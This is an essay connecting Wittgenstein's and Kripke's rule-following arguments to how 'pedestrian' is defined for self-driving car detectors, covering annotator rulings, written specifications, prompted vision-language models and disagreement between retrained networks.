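Wittgenstein's remarks in the *Philosophical Investigations* are more about training than about tests. In section 198 he asks what a signpost has to do with what a walker does. He suggests that perhaps other people have trained the walker to react to it in a certain way, but adds that this explains only how the walker came to follow signposts. The walker's reaction counts as following a signpost because there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. In the next section he says that it could not have happened only once in history that someone obeyed a rule. By the same reasoning, someone who made up a word, attached it to one photograph and never used it again would not have classified anything.

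Section 208 describes how a teacher might train a learner who doesn't yet have concepts such as "same". The teacher shows him the same colours and shapes, gets him to continue a pattern, and responds with agreement, rejection or encouragement. Wittgenstein says that the teacher conveys no less than he knows himself. On this account, the makers of a dataset also learned the word by example and correction, so they have nothing further in mind that their examples fail to pass on, contrary to what the sceptical arguments suggested. If someone keeps asking them why a woman waiting at a kerb is a pedestrian, they soon run out of reasons. In section 217 Wittgenstein compares this to a spade that hits bedrock and turns, at which point a person is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

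The custom also requires people to agree in how they apply definitions, as well as on the definitions themselves. In section 242, Wittgenstein says that what people call measuring depends partly on a certain constancy in the results. If the same table came out at a different length every time, people could still define a metre, but they wouldn't be measuring. Similarly, if two annotators recited the same instructions but boxed different things in nearly every photograph, "pedestrian" would have no use as a label. The view therefore requires annotators to agree most of the time, and how often they do is an empirical matter.

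On this view, agreement among annotators gives the label its use, and the photograph then determines whether a particular label is correct. Annotators therefore can't make a lamp post a person by voting. Wittgenstein draws a similar distinction when he has an objector ask whether human agreement decides what is true. He replies that what people *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use.

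Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls the charge by Kripke's early critics that he neglected the remarks just after the paradox. They thought Wittgenstein meant those remarks to dissolve the paradox by exposing the mistaken assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. John McDowell, the best known of these critics, argued in 1984 that a practice isn't one more interpretation, supplied by the community when the individual's have failed. On his view, someone who has grown up with signposts simply sees which way to go. McDowell also rejected the opposite mistake of describing a practice as a number of people whose responses happen to match, because responses described that way are neither right nor wrong. *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, a paper on his reading, identifies his target as the idea that people's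 inclinations to respond somehow determine what is correct in a new case.

McDowell's account fits the annotator who marks the woman at the kerb, because the annotator sees a pedestrian without first choosing how to interpret the instructions. It helps less when two equally well-trained annotators see the same object differently.

### Extending a word to something new

Goodman's own answer to his riddle also relied on what people have done in the past. To project a predicate is to extend a generalisation that uses it from observed cases to unobserved ones. A predicate is better *entrenched* the more often people have projected it, or another predicate with the same extension. When two generalisations fit the observations equally well but make conflicting predictions, Goodman kept the one whose predicate is much better entrenched. Although the vocabularies of green and grue are symmetrical,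 "green" is much better entrenched, because people have projected it countless times and "grue" hardly ever.

Entrenchment rules out persequins and quedestrians without any appeal to nature or simplicity, but it doesn't help much in choosing between familiar words. "Person" and "person on foot" both have long records of use, and someone on a skateboard is a person but isn't on foot.

In his 1974 essay "Second Thoughts on Paradigms", Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, describes a boy called Johnny who learns to tell swans, geese and ducks apart while walking through a zoo with his father. The father points and names, Johnny tries the names himself, and the father corrects his mistakes. By the end Johnny can sort the birds as well as his father, though neither has stated a definition. Kuhn thought that people can manage without definitions as long as the families they name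 don't merge into each other. Swans and ducks meet this condition, but streets contain many things between a pedestrian and a rider, and manufacturers keep inventing more.

Johnny's father can correct him because he already knows the three kinds. But if a bird turns up that resembles a goose and a swan about equally, the father has nobody to ask. The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor built a general theory, finitism, on such cases. At any time, people have applied a word to a finite number of things. Applying it to another means judging whether the new thing is similar enough to the old ones, and nothing in the past compels either answer. Their judgement becomes one of the examples for the next judgement, and people can revise it later. On this view, the word has no extension fixed in advance. If finitism is right, a set of labelled images does not determine how later images must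 be labelled.

The philosopher George Wilson reached a related position from Kripke's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought the sceptic had refuted only one conception of facts about meaning, in which a speaker first singles out a property, such as being green, and then makes it the standard for a word's later use. Wilson denied that anyone can single out a property in this way without already using language. He concluded that there are facts about what people mean, but that these get "settled only over the course of time". Michael Kremer replied in 2000 that this risks collapsing into subjectivism, since it is hard to see what a speaker could get wrong if her own later use helps settle what she meant. Alexander Miller argued in 2010 that the sceptic's challenge applies to Wilson's picture too.

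### A traveller on a motorised suitcase

Suppose an annotator labelling images recorded outside an airport finds a traveller riding a motorised suitcase over a crossing. The company's instructions put walkers and wheelchair users in the class "pedestrian", and people on bicycles, scooters and motorcycles in a separate class, "rider". Under the four features used to describe the six labelled objects, the traveller is 1100 (human-shaped and living, but neither upright nor on foot). The wheelchair user has the same description and is labelled "yes". The annotator still hesitates, because the suitcase has a motor and handlebars, which the four features don't cover.

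A labeller asks her supervisor how to label a traveller riding a powered suitcase, and the supervisor compares earlier cases. The traveller sits low and moves at walking pace among people on foot, like a wheelchair user, but steers a powered device, like someone on a scooter. The supervisor asks the engineers what they will do with the label. They explain that the car's software predicts that pedestrians will change direction suddenly and riders will keep going, and that people on suitcases wobble about. The supervisor therefore rules that the traveller is a pedestrian.

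To spare other annotators the same query, the supervisor adds a sentence to the instructions saying that anyone sitting on a device that goes no faster than walking pace is a pedestrian. Besides people on suitcases, this covers children in battery-powered toy cars, whom the annotators have been marking as riders for years. Either somebody has to search the old images and relabel the children, or the supervisor has to narrow her sentence. Finitists would expect this, since a decision about one object changes the examples against which people compare the others.

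Relabelling changes the detector's score even though its outputs stay the same. Suppose the test set contains 40 children in toy cars, and the detector calls 30 of them pedestrians and 10 of them riders. Changing the children's label from "rider" to "pedestrian" reduces its mistakes about them from 30 to 10. The engineers then retrain the detector on images with the revised labels, test it and send its failures back to the annotators. Eventually an annotator finds a man standing on a slow luggage trolley and has to ask the supervisor how to label him.

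On the practice view, this whole cycle defines the class, and the dataset is its record to date. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) draw this contrast for language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They argue that an ongoing practice keeps a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments". The toy-car case shows the problem with treating the record as the definition. A detector that had called all 40 children pedestrians from the start would have had the worst possible score on them until the ruling.

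Other institutions work in the same way. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, imagine a chess tournament in which players have one minute for each move. A player knocks over some pieces during her turn and puts them back, and it is unclear whether that time counts towards her minute. The organisers can add a rule, but the new rule will have loopholes too. In common-law systems, courts decide cases that the rules leave unclear, and later courts refer to those decisions. A similar problem arose in mathematics in early modern Europe, when the French mathematician Antoine Arnauld pointed out that if negative numbers obey the usual rules of proportion, then −1 is to 1 as 1 is to −1, so that a smaller number stands to a larger one as the larger stands to the smaller. It was unclear whether negative numbers counted as numbers until mathematicians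 changed the rules.

*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) describes a method for continuing a sequence of datasets. It summarises each dataset by statistics such as its size, its spread and the balance of its classes. It extends the trend in those statistics to get one target for the next dataset, and averages them to get a second, which keeps the result similar to earlier datasets. It then builds candidates by recombining the old datasets with a little noise, and picks the one that best matches both targets. Because the method uses only the old datasets, it won't produce a motorised suitcase for anyone to classify if they contain none. It therefore can't take over the labellers' job of ruling on new kinds of case.

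### Whether all the annotators can be wrong

If the annotators' practice defines the class, it seems they can't all be mistaken about it at once. Yet people readily admit that there are things everyone once got wrong. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Philip Pettit (2023) tries to allow for such shared mistakes. He imagines creatures like us who don't yet follow rules, and asks which practices would lead them to start.

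Pettit's creatures begin, like many animals, with the ability to respond to patterns. A pigeon conditioned to peck at triangular doors for food will also peck at triangular doors it has never seen. Pettit denies that the pigeon is following a rule, because it has no thought of triangles as such and isn't trying to get them right. His creatures come to think of patterns as such by acting together. To hunt together, each must know which kind of animal the others want, and they may invent a word for it, such as "tigroo". But if two of them disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, they may still just walk away, each satisfied with his own response.

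Teaching changes this, because teachers and learners assume there is one pattern for both of them to recognise. When they disagree, they conclude that something has gone wrong on one side, such as a bad view of the animal or faulty eyesight, and they usually ask other people to find out which side it is. A lone dissenter about a colour probably has a defect of vision, so Pettit's creatures defer to the majority to get the colour right, not merely to fit in. The majority's opinion is therefore evidence, and it can mislead if the same obstacle affects a whole generation. Pettit's example is a recent suggestion that painters hardly used violet before the 1860s because people hadn't yet evolved enough sensitivity to see it properly. New violet pigments reached the market at about that time, which may be a better explanation, but a shared defect of this kind is clearly possible.

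Annotators can be wrong together in the way Pettit describes. Suppose ten of them mark nobody in a night image, and an engineer later brightens it to reveal a man in dark clothes at the edge of the road. All ten will immediately agree that they missed a pedestrian. This verdict comes from the practice itself, because annotators already treat darkness as an obstacle to seeing what is there.

The traveller on the suitcase is different. Nothing hides her, so better light or a sharper camera won't change either side's mind. Pettit allows that the application of some words rests partly on convention. He mentions the question of whether a telephone booth is a kind of box, where the majority is right because it decides the answer. He also notes that people may treat a persistent disagreement as a sign that the word isn't defined for such cases. These seem to be the right models for the suitcase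 case before the supervisor's ruling.

Her ruling could still be bad. If she had put people on suitcases in a class that the car's software ignores, and a car had then hit one of them, nobody would have accepted that classification as an excuse. The company labels pedestrians so that its cars won't hit them, and anyone can criticise a ruling for defeating that purpose. This criticism doesn't require a hidden fact about what the word had always meant.

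### Whether the sceptic can ask again

Kripke's sceptic will probably turn to the community next. The annotators, taken together, have labelled finitely many objects. Let "quedestrian" stand for a class that agrees with every label anyone has given but leaves out people on some device that nobody has yet built. What makes it true that the annotators, as a group, have been marking pedestrians and not quedestrians? They have no larger group to check them. Appealing to how they would respond brings back the earlier problems with dispositions, since they would all miss the man in dark clothes. McCullagh (2002), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*, gives a general form of the objection. Some readers of Wittgenstein think that explaining correctness by rules leads to a regress, and that practices stop it. McCullagh answers that if there is a regress of rules, there is also a regress of practices.

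Kripke could reply that he never claimed that facts about the community determine what Jones means, only that the community's agreement entitles people to say that Jones means addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the usual objection to this reply, which Boghossian and others have made. Even if statements about what people mean do not state facts, there must still be conditions under which it is correct to make them. Suppose a supervisor may say "Anna has grasped the label" when Anna passes the checks. Under a rival condition, the supervisor may say it when Anna passes, until some future date, and when Anna fails after that. Everything the supervisors have done so far fits both conditions, so the sceptic can ask which one governs the statement. If no fact about the supervisors settles this, Kripke's solution has no more content than the notion of meaning it was supposed to rescue.

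This objection seems decisive against a theory that promises to build meaning out of agreement.

This objection is weaker against someone who never made that promise. McDowell would say that the sceptic has reintroduced the old assumption by describing the practice as a list of past responses that still needs interpreting. McCullagh likewise suggests that Wittgenstein discussed practices to draw attention to neglected aspects of rule-following, not to give it a foundation.

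Finitists can agree with the sceptic that nothing the annotators have done compels them to include people on a device that nobody has built. When someone builds it, the annotators will compare it with earlier cases and decide, and anyone who proposes the quedestrian answer will have to persuade the others. This position is consistent but a poor basis for a safety argument. A car may encounter the first such device months before an annotator does, and until the annotators decide, the detector's output is neither correct nor incorrect as a label, and people can object to it only on the basis of what the labels are for.

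### Whether the detector takes part

Barman and colleagues add that a practice can fix which answers count as correct "without telling us what capacity produces it". A detector could match the annotators' answers on every image without doing what they do to reach them. Such a detector would resemble Pettit's pigeon. Pettit says engineers could build a simple robot to do what the pigeon does. He would even credit the robot with beliefs about doors, but not with following a rule.

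This depends on how an agent handles its mistakes, not on how much it thinks. Pettit accepts that people mostly apply words out of habit. He compares them to a cowboy who lets the cattle move on their own and steps in only when one strays. Someone who takes a pepper for a tomato will notice on biting into it, and will then look more carefully. A detector that takes single images has no similar way to notice a mistake. If it ignores a skateboarder, it treats nothing in its later input as a sign of error. Engineers can add a monitor that flags unfamiliar images, but people still have to decide what the flagged objects are.

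Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya make a similar distinction in their work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They argue that people follow rules alike because they share training, social groups and culture, not because the rules leave no choice. This is why people with similar training often agree even in new situations. Machines, they say, don't "reassess" when a situation is new. That is true of a detector with frozen parameters, but it is less convincing about machines in general, since a language model can change its verdict on a case when someone gives it a reason.

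They also criticise the common remedy of adding exceptions after each failure. When a Google image classifier labelled black people as gorillas, Google stopped it from using "gorilla" and similar labels, which removed the offensive output but didn't teach the classifier the difference. They propose instead that machines learn from watching people carry out instructions in many contexts, or from trainers who say only whether a result is satisfactory. Both methods would include information about the trainers' backgrounds. They haven't tested these proposals, and concede that no such training settles what to do in a situation nobody foresaw.

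A detector's outputs can be right or wrong by the practice's standards even if the detector takes no part in the practice. Similarly, people can say that a thermometer reads two degrees too high, though it takes no part in the practice of measuring. But the detector can't take account of the rulings annotators make between retrainings, so it goes on applying the class as their earlier rulings left it.

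Models can also influence labellers, in projects where people only correct labels that a model has drawn. Wittgenstein describes someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true. An annotator who accepts the model's boxes without really looking provides no more confirmation than a second copy of the paper, and a detector that scores well against those labels has partly been checked against a model's own output. If nobody ever rejects a box, any box the model draws counts as correct, just as any answer Jones gave did when nobody else judged her answers. A company can guard against this by having people who haven't seen the model's labels label some images from scratch.

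## The view that examples need a written description beside them

Many engineers think that a training set needs a written description beside it, because a description can cover devices that annotators haven't yet seen and so can't rule on. The supervisor who ruled that anyone sitting on a device no faster than walking pace is a pedestrian was thinking of motorised suitcases, but her rule also covers any slow device with a seat that somebody invents next year.

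### A rule that fits in one line

Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could specify "pedestrian" completely, but they recommended that engineers write down the parts they can, such as the rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.74 metres) tall. Engineers can build this rule into training, check the finished model against it, or have a program discard every detection that breaks it.

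The rule is a partial specification, because it allows only the answer "no" for an object over 9 feet but allows either answer for anything shorter. Suppose a detector whose training set contained no labelled billboards draws a box around the 13-foot woman on one. The filter still removes the box. To do this, the car has to measure the distance to the object, for example by radar, because a nearby child and a distant giant can fill the same number of pixels in the image.

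A rule of this sort can only remove detections, so it won't help the detector find a skateboarder it has missed. A life-size figure on a bus shelter also passes the test. The rule is slightly false, too. A street performer on stilts can be over 9 feet tall, and the filter would delete her just as it deletes the woman on the billboard. An engineer who thinks of stilts beforehand can raise the limit or make the car brake for tall objects anyway, but the rule itself doesn't show that either change is needed.

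### Descriptions mined from books and pictures

Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, tried to generate a much longer description automatically and use it to choose training images. They collected words that often appear within four words of "pedestrian" in Google Books, and kept 135 of them after comparing how Wikipedia and Google News use each word. They then ran an existing model on 52,010 images from five datasets of people to list the objects around each person and how the person related to them. The team used both sources to assemble short statements such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair", "pedestrian carrying umbrella" and "pedestrian riding skateboard".

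They then looked for statements not illustrated by any image in CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes with 2,975 training images. From the other four datasets, they added 2,797 images that illustrated the missing statements, then retrained two detectors. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects that annotators marked and draws fewer boxes that match nothing. On the test images, one detector's score rose from 30 to 39 and the other's from 15 to 27.

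Extra images usually help a detector whatever they show, so the team also retrained the weaker detector with the same number of images picked at random from the same sources. It scored 25. The paper's text gives the gain from random images as about one point, but its charts show ten, which leaves two points to attribute to the description. Nearly half of the 841 test images also came from the four added datasets, which favours any detector trained on more images from them.

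The statements record what appears near the word "pedestrian" or near a person in a photograph, not what makes somebody a pedestrian. They include "pedestrian riding motorcycle" and "pedestrian has-a motorist", so if the supervisor's company adopted them as a definition, it would merge its pedestrian and rider categories.

Written descriptions are more useful as a checklist. Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *CADE*, built one for "pedestrian" from text alone. They had a program sort 51,963 documents on related words into 452 topics, then checked which topics matched anything visible in three driving datasets. For 48% of the topics, nothing did. The gaps included a whole branch about people with walking disabilities, which a dataset maker could fill straight away. But another missing topic had the key words "stochastic", "Brownian", "Markov" and "diffusion", and Barzamini and Rahimi took it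 to be about pedestrians who walk randomly. These words belong to the random walk, a mathematical model of chance movement, which no street photograph could illustrate. The 48% figure therefore overstates the gaps, and someone who already knows what a pedestrian is has to check the list.

### Whether the description needs a description

A sceptic can grant that descriptions cover more cases than examples do and still ask what fixes the meaning of the words in a description. In section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein suggests keeping the word "interpretation" for the substitution of one expression of a rule for another. A written description of "pedestrian" is an interpretation in this sense. If annotators need a rule before they can apply "pedestrian", they seem to need another before they can apply words in the description, such as "living" or "person", and a further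 one for the words in that rule.

Even the 9-foot rule raises the problem. A tall man might carry his daughter on his shoulders, with her raised hand more than 9 feet above the road. The company can add that height means the height of one person from the soles to the crown of the head. Someone could then ask about hats, or about a single box that the detector has drawn around both people. Each addition settles one question but introduces new words, which can raise further questions.

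Wittgenstein describes a similar case in section 86. A builder's assistant has a chart that pairs written signs with pictures of building stones. He finds the sign, runs his finger across to the picture beside it and fetches that stone. Somebody could add arrows to the chart to show that he should read straight across, or different arrows to show that he should read diagonally. Wittgenstein asks whether we can't imagine further rules to explain the arrows. But he also asks whether the chart was incomplete without them, and the natural answer is no, because the assistant was already fetching the right stones.

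Labelling instructions can be complete in the same sense if annotators won't misread them in ways that affect how the car drives. Annotators have applied "living" to trees, pets and relatives all their lives, so a strange reading of the word would conflict with those uses as well as with the six labels. Those uses are finite too, so they don't refute Kripke's sceptic, but no annotator would follow the rival readings that still fit them.

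A detector trained only on pixels and boxes takes no written description as input. A description can affect the detector only through people who use it, for example, to write a filter, choose images or decide which objects to box.

### "Living human beings, however they move"

Without a description, 1,024 classes fit the six labelled objects described earlier. Suppose the makers now add the sentence "Pedestrians are living human beings, however they move." This excludes five of the ten unlabelled descriptions, which are of lifeless things. It includes the skateboarder (1110) and the person crawling (1101), since both are living and human-shaped, so it rules out quedestrians, the class that omitted them. It also rules out persequins, because a mannequin is not alive, whether or not it has been examined.

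Three unlabelled descriptions remain, 0100, 0110 and 0111, all of living things that are not human-shaped. The last fits both an ostrich and a person walking in a barrel-shaped costume. The sentence classifies both correctly, but the four features can't tell them apart. With three descriptions unlabelled, 2^3 = 8 of the 1,024 classes are still possible. If the makers decide to ignore costumes, only one class is.

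The sentence also covers people the makers may not want to include. "However they move" applies to cyclists, motorcyclists and everyone on a bus. A driver seen through a windscreen has the same description as the wheelchair user, 1100, so the labels can't exclude him either. To exclude drivers and riders, the makers would have to add something like "not in or on a vehicle" and then say whether a wheelchair or a skateboard is a vehicle. "Living" is also a problem, because an annotator can't tell from a photograph whether a man lying in the road is alive, and the car should avoid him in either case.

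Still, the sentence can reveal mistakes that more labels of the same kind would not. If the annotators have left every crawling person unmarked, an auditor who has only the images will find the labels consistent, but one who also has the sentence can say that they are wrong. Correction can also go the other way, as it did with the dictionary definition that left out wheelchair users. When the sentence and the labels conflict, the makers have to decide which to change.

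### Longer instructions, tested on annotators

In 2023 a team in biomedical imaging tested whether longer instructions make annotators more accurate. The annotators outlined the surgical instruments in 234 frames from videos of keyhole operations. Each person received one of three versions of the instructions. The first was 168 words long. The second was 446 words long and added counterexamples and uncommon cases, such as text displayed over the image. The third added pictures to the longer text, including pictures of rare cases. The team recruited 156 annotators from four annotation companies and 708 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each of the five providers annotated every frame four times under each version, which produced 14,040 annotated images.

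The team counted a severe error when an annotator's work on a frame had no overlap with at least one instrument. With the longer text, the number of severe errors rose by 0.4% at the median provider, and the statistical analysis found no significant difference from the minimal text. Adding pictures to the longer text reduced severe errors at all five providers, by a median of 33.9%. With the pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those under the minimal text (95% interval roughly 0.28 to 0.50). The pictures helped annotators recognise what to mark, mostly in difficult images, but made no significant difference to how well they outlined the instruments they found.

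This result gives little support to the idea that written rules cover the cases examples miss, since the longer text described uncommon cases and the annotators still missed them. But the test doesn't show that pictures work without words, because no group received pictures alone, and the version with pictures contained 961 words, more than twice as many as the longer text. It also used one dataset, of objects that most annotators had probably never handled. Annotators already know what a pedestrian is, so instructions for labelling pedestrians mostly have to settle odd cases, and a sentence may do that better than it teaches someone to recognise an unfamiliar tool. The annotators' background mattered more than the instructions. Under the same conditions, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker.

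### Names, instructions and examples, tested on models

Some newer detectors can take a written description. Vision-language models learn from vast numbers of captioned images, so a user can type a class name and get bounding boxes without labelling anything. Researchers can give the same model a name, a longer text, some example images or a combination, and compare the scores.

Madan, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models*, compared class names, labelled examples and both together on nuImages, a set of street scenes with 18 classes. The dataset's instructions contain conventions that can't be guessed from the names. For example, the box for a bicycle must include its rider. The model MQ-GLIP scored 17.0 mAP from class names, 14.1 from ten labelled examples per class and 21.4 from both. On the rarest classes the scores were 8.4, 3.3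 and 10.3, so names and examples each contributed something that the other lacked.

The text in that comparison was only names, however. When the team added descriptions that the language model GPT-4o had written from the examples, the overall score rose by just 0.6, but the gain varied widely between classes. The score for "pushable-pullable", the dataset's name for things like carts and wheelbarrows, rose from 3.6 to 15.3, while the score for "debris" did not change. The choice of examples mattered too, at least when there were few. With five per class, picking the most effective of three random sets for each class raised another detector's score from 16.6 to 18.3, but with thirty per class it added only 0.1.

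Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, tested full instructions on 100 datasets of things uncommon in web images, such as X-rays and aerial photographs. Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *DetPO*, repeated the comparison with newer models on 20 of these datasets. The table gives the average mAP.

| Model | Datasets | Class names | With instructions | With instructions and example images |
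|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 100 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 13.3 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-VL (30B) | 20 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Instructions raised the score by one or two points for three of the models and halved it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Example images in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score slightly and lowered Qwen3-VL's. *FewMMBench*, a 2026 benchmark for models that handle both text and images, likewise found limited gains from examples in the prompt on object recognition. Some of these differences may be noise. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that scores on the 20 datasets varied by 20 to 28% between repeated runs of its own method, and counts differences of less than about one point on a single dataset as ties.

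Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that extra text confused the models because they had learned to detect objects from prompts in a rigid format. The instructions may also have been weak. GPT-4o drafted them, often relying on the class name and overlooking the pictures, and people then corrected the drafts. They weren't the instructions the original annotators had followed. The results also don't carry over easily to pedestrians, because the benchmark deliberately leaves out common classes.

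Examples helped far more when researchers trained a model on them. GroundingDINO, a detector that takes text prompts, scored 15.7 on the 100 datasets when given only class names. It scored 33.3 after fine-tuning (further training that adjusts the model's parameters) on ten examples per class. No written text in these experiments brought a comparable gain.

In *AutoExpert*, Ma, Hua and Kong (2025) worked from the real annotation guidelines of nuScenes, a driving dataset with the same convention about bicycles and riders. GPT-4o read the guidelines and proposed other names for each class, such as "law enforcement officer" for "police officer", and the team kept whichever worked best with GroundingDINO. They also fine-tuned the detector on four to eight images per class. The scores for two-dimensional boxes were as follows.

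| | Original names | Names refined from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| **No fine-tuning** | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| **Fine-tuned on example images** | 20.0 | 20.8 |

Better names added 1.3 points without fine-tuning and 0.8 with it, while fine-tuning on the images added about 3 points with either set of names. The gain from names also depended partly on examples, because the team chose the names by their scores on 570 labelled frames. A new name also can't convey everything in the guidelines. For example, a model can learn to include the rider from a box drawn around both bicycle and rider, but not from a synonym for "bicycle".

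Gare and colleagues turned this dependence into a method. Their program has a model describe a class from ten examples, then runs the model with that description on the same images. The program then has the model revise the text to exclude anything it wrongly boxed and include anything it missed. In one volleyball class, the model removed "black jersey" from the description after missing a player, and added "actively jumping" after a false detection. The supervisor with the motorised suitcase revised her instructions in much the same way. For Qwen3-VL the average rose from 11.9 to 19.4, though part of this gain came from having the model attach a confidence score to each box. The model derived the rewritten text from the examples, so the text contained no new rulings about the class. It changed how the model generalised from them, which makes it a source of inductive bias. The fine-tuned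 GroundingDINO still led on these datasets, with 33.4.

Descriptions may also work better when written for each example rather than for a whole class. In *Instruction Distillation*, Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026) had a model write a short rule for each training image, covering its general appearance, how the class differs from similar ones and a likely confusion. To classify a new image, their program finds the most similar training images and gives the model the rules written for them. On a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, with ten retrieved images, the model got 85% right on average with these rules and 66% with one description per class. Across seven datasets, the smaller of two models averaged 56.3% with short prompts containing only pictures, and about 75% when they contained rules or a mixture of rules and pictures. The mixture reached 81.0% in longer prompts. These tests covered only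 classification, where the model doesn't have to find the object first, but they suggest that labelling instructions should have a line of text under each example picture as well as a definition at the top.

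## Do models trained on the same labels agree about new cases?

Labels, instructions and built-in preferences together produce a detector that gives an output for every image. But a second copy trained on the same labels may give different outputs for some images. The views described so far depend on how often that happens.

Suppose a company trains fifty detectors on the same labels, all equally good on held-back images, and shows them a person crawling across the road. If all fifty draw a box, the labels and the learner's preferences have together settled the case, even though a rival class that leaves the person out also fits every label. If about half draw one, the labels leave the class open in practice as well as in logic, and the person's safety depends on which detector the company installed. People who think the learner's preferences fix the class need something like the first result.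 The second would suit those who rely on annotators to keep ruling on new cases. A sampling guarantee could hold either way, because it limits only the total share of cases a detector gets wrong.

### Fifty copies of one network

Copies of a network trained on the same labels differ because training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines, among other things, the network's starting parameters and the order in which it receives the images.

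*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google, reports the best-known experiment on the effects of the seed. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 networks of a common design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and varied only the seed. Accuracy on held-back photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so the scores were too close to choose between the networks. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, and these averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points.

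They then gave both groups stress tests, which are sets of images that differ from the training images in a known way. One of these, ObjectNet, shows household objects from odd angles and against odd backgrounds. The table gives the percentage of images to which two copies assigned different labels. For comparison, its second column gives the least disagreement one would expect on ImageNet if the copies made their mistakes independently. (For ResNet-50, one copy would be right and the other wrong on 2 × 0.759 × 0.241 = 36.6% of images.)

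| | ImageNet, if mistakes were independent | ImageNet, measured | ObjectNet, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | at least 36.6 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
| **BiT** | at least 23.8 | 6.4 | 25.3 |

On ordinary photographs the copies agreed much more than they would have if their mistakes were independent, so they must share most of their errors. On ObjectNet, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on half the images. Part of that increase comes from difficulty, since networks make many more mistakes on ObjectNet and two wrong answers can differ. Even so, the manufacturer's car would have behaved differently if its network had been trained with another random seed. The BiT copies disagreed less, probably in part because they all started from the same pretrained network and so shared most of their training.

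In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness in each pool and holding the others fixed. Changing the starting parameters often produced more disagreement about individual cases than changing the order of the data or which parts of the network dropout switched off during training. The number of networks in a pool that performed nearly equally well poorly predicted how much they disagreed.

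This complicates the view that the learner's preferences fix the class. The preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured is part of a network's design, and the network's makers can study it. The starting parameters, however, come from a random number generator. If they determine whether the skateboarder gets a box, "preference" is not an accurate word for what selected the class.

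### Detectors with the same score

Retrained detectors usually get almost the same overall score. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors three times each on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with boxes around 80 kinds of object. Average precision, scored from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation between runs of only 0.06 to 0.15. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested recognition of objects without their usual neighbours, which is closer to an unseen case, and the standard deviation between runs was still at most 0.5 points. This is some evidence that training reliably picks one class, though all the runs started from pretrained networks.

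However, detectors with equal scores can make different mistakes. Two detectors that each miss ten pedestrians in a hundred may miss the same ten or twenty different people. Averaging the detectors' outputs can test this, because it gains nothing if they all make the same mistakes. On *Cityscapes*, a set of street scenes from a driver's viewpoint, *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports a mean score of 51.46 for five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The average of the five detectors' outputs scored 54.29, more than three standard deviations higher. The detectors must therefore have disagreed about individual objects in the street.

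Differences between runs also affect what a comparison between two designs can prove. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a statistical method used in medical imaging, and calculates how much more evidence a researcher then needs to call one model better than another.

*Losing the name before the box* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about detectors. Companies often take a detector that has learned many kinds of object and fine-tune it on a few hundred images of the kinds they care about. The team tested how well such a detector still finds everything else. They measured its coverage, the share of objects outside its new list of classes that were closely overlapped by at least one of the 300 candidate regions it ranked highest in each image. A detector in a car needs something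 like this coverage, because the planning software can't avoid an object for which it receives no box.

Five copies of one detector, YOLOX, fine-tuned with different seeds, differed by up to 1.54 points in ordinary test score and 2.25 points in coverage, and the copy with the best test score had the worst coverage. Another detector, OWLv2, varied far more, losing between 9.5 and 33.9% of its original coverage depending on the seed, while its average score on its new classes rose from 63.79 to 79.77. Two versions of YOLOX had the same test score, 18.16, but covered 61.1% and 72.5% of the other objects. The second blends the parameters from before and after fine-tuning, so the 11-point gap comes from the change in method rather than the seed.

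Engineers would normally keep whichever detector scores best on held-back images. Bui and colleagues tried this rule on many versions of YOLOX, which differed in random seed and in how much of the network fine-tuning could change. The higher-scoring of two versions had better coverage in only 12 to 21% of pairs, which is worse than chance. For another detector, RF-DETR, the test score had almost no relation to coverage. The detectors could detect all these kinds of object before fine-tuning, so the experiment measures forgetting. It remains an open question whether the versions would also disagree about something truly new, such as a motorised suitcase.

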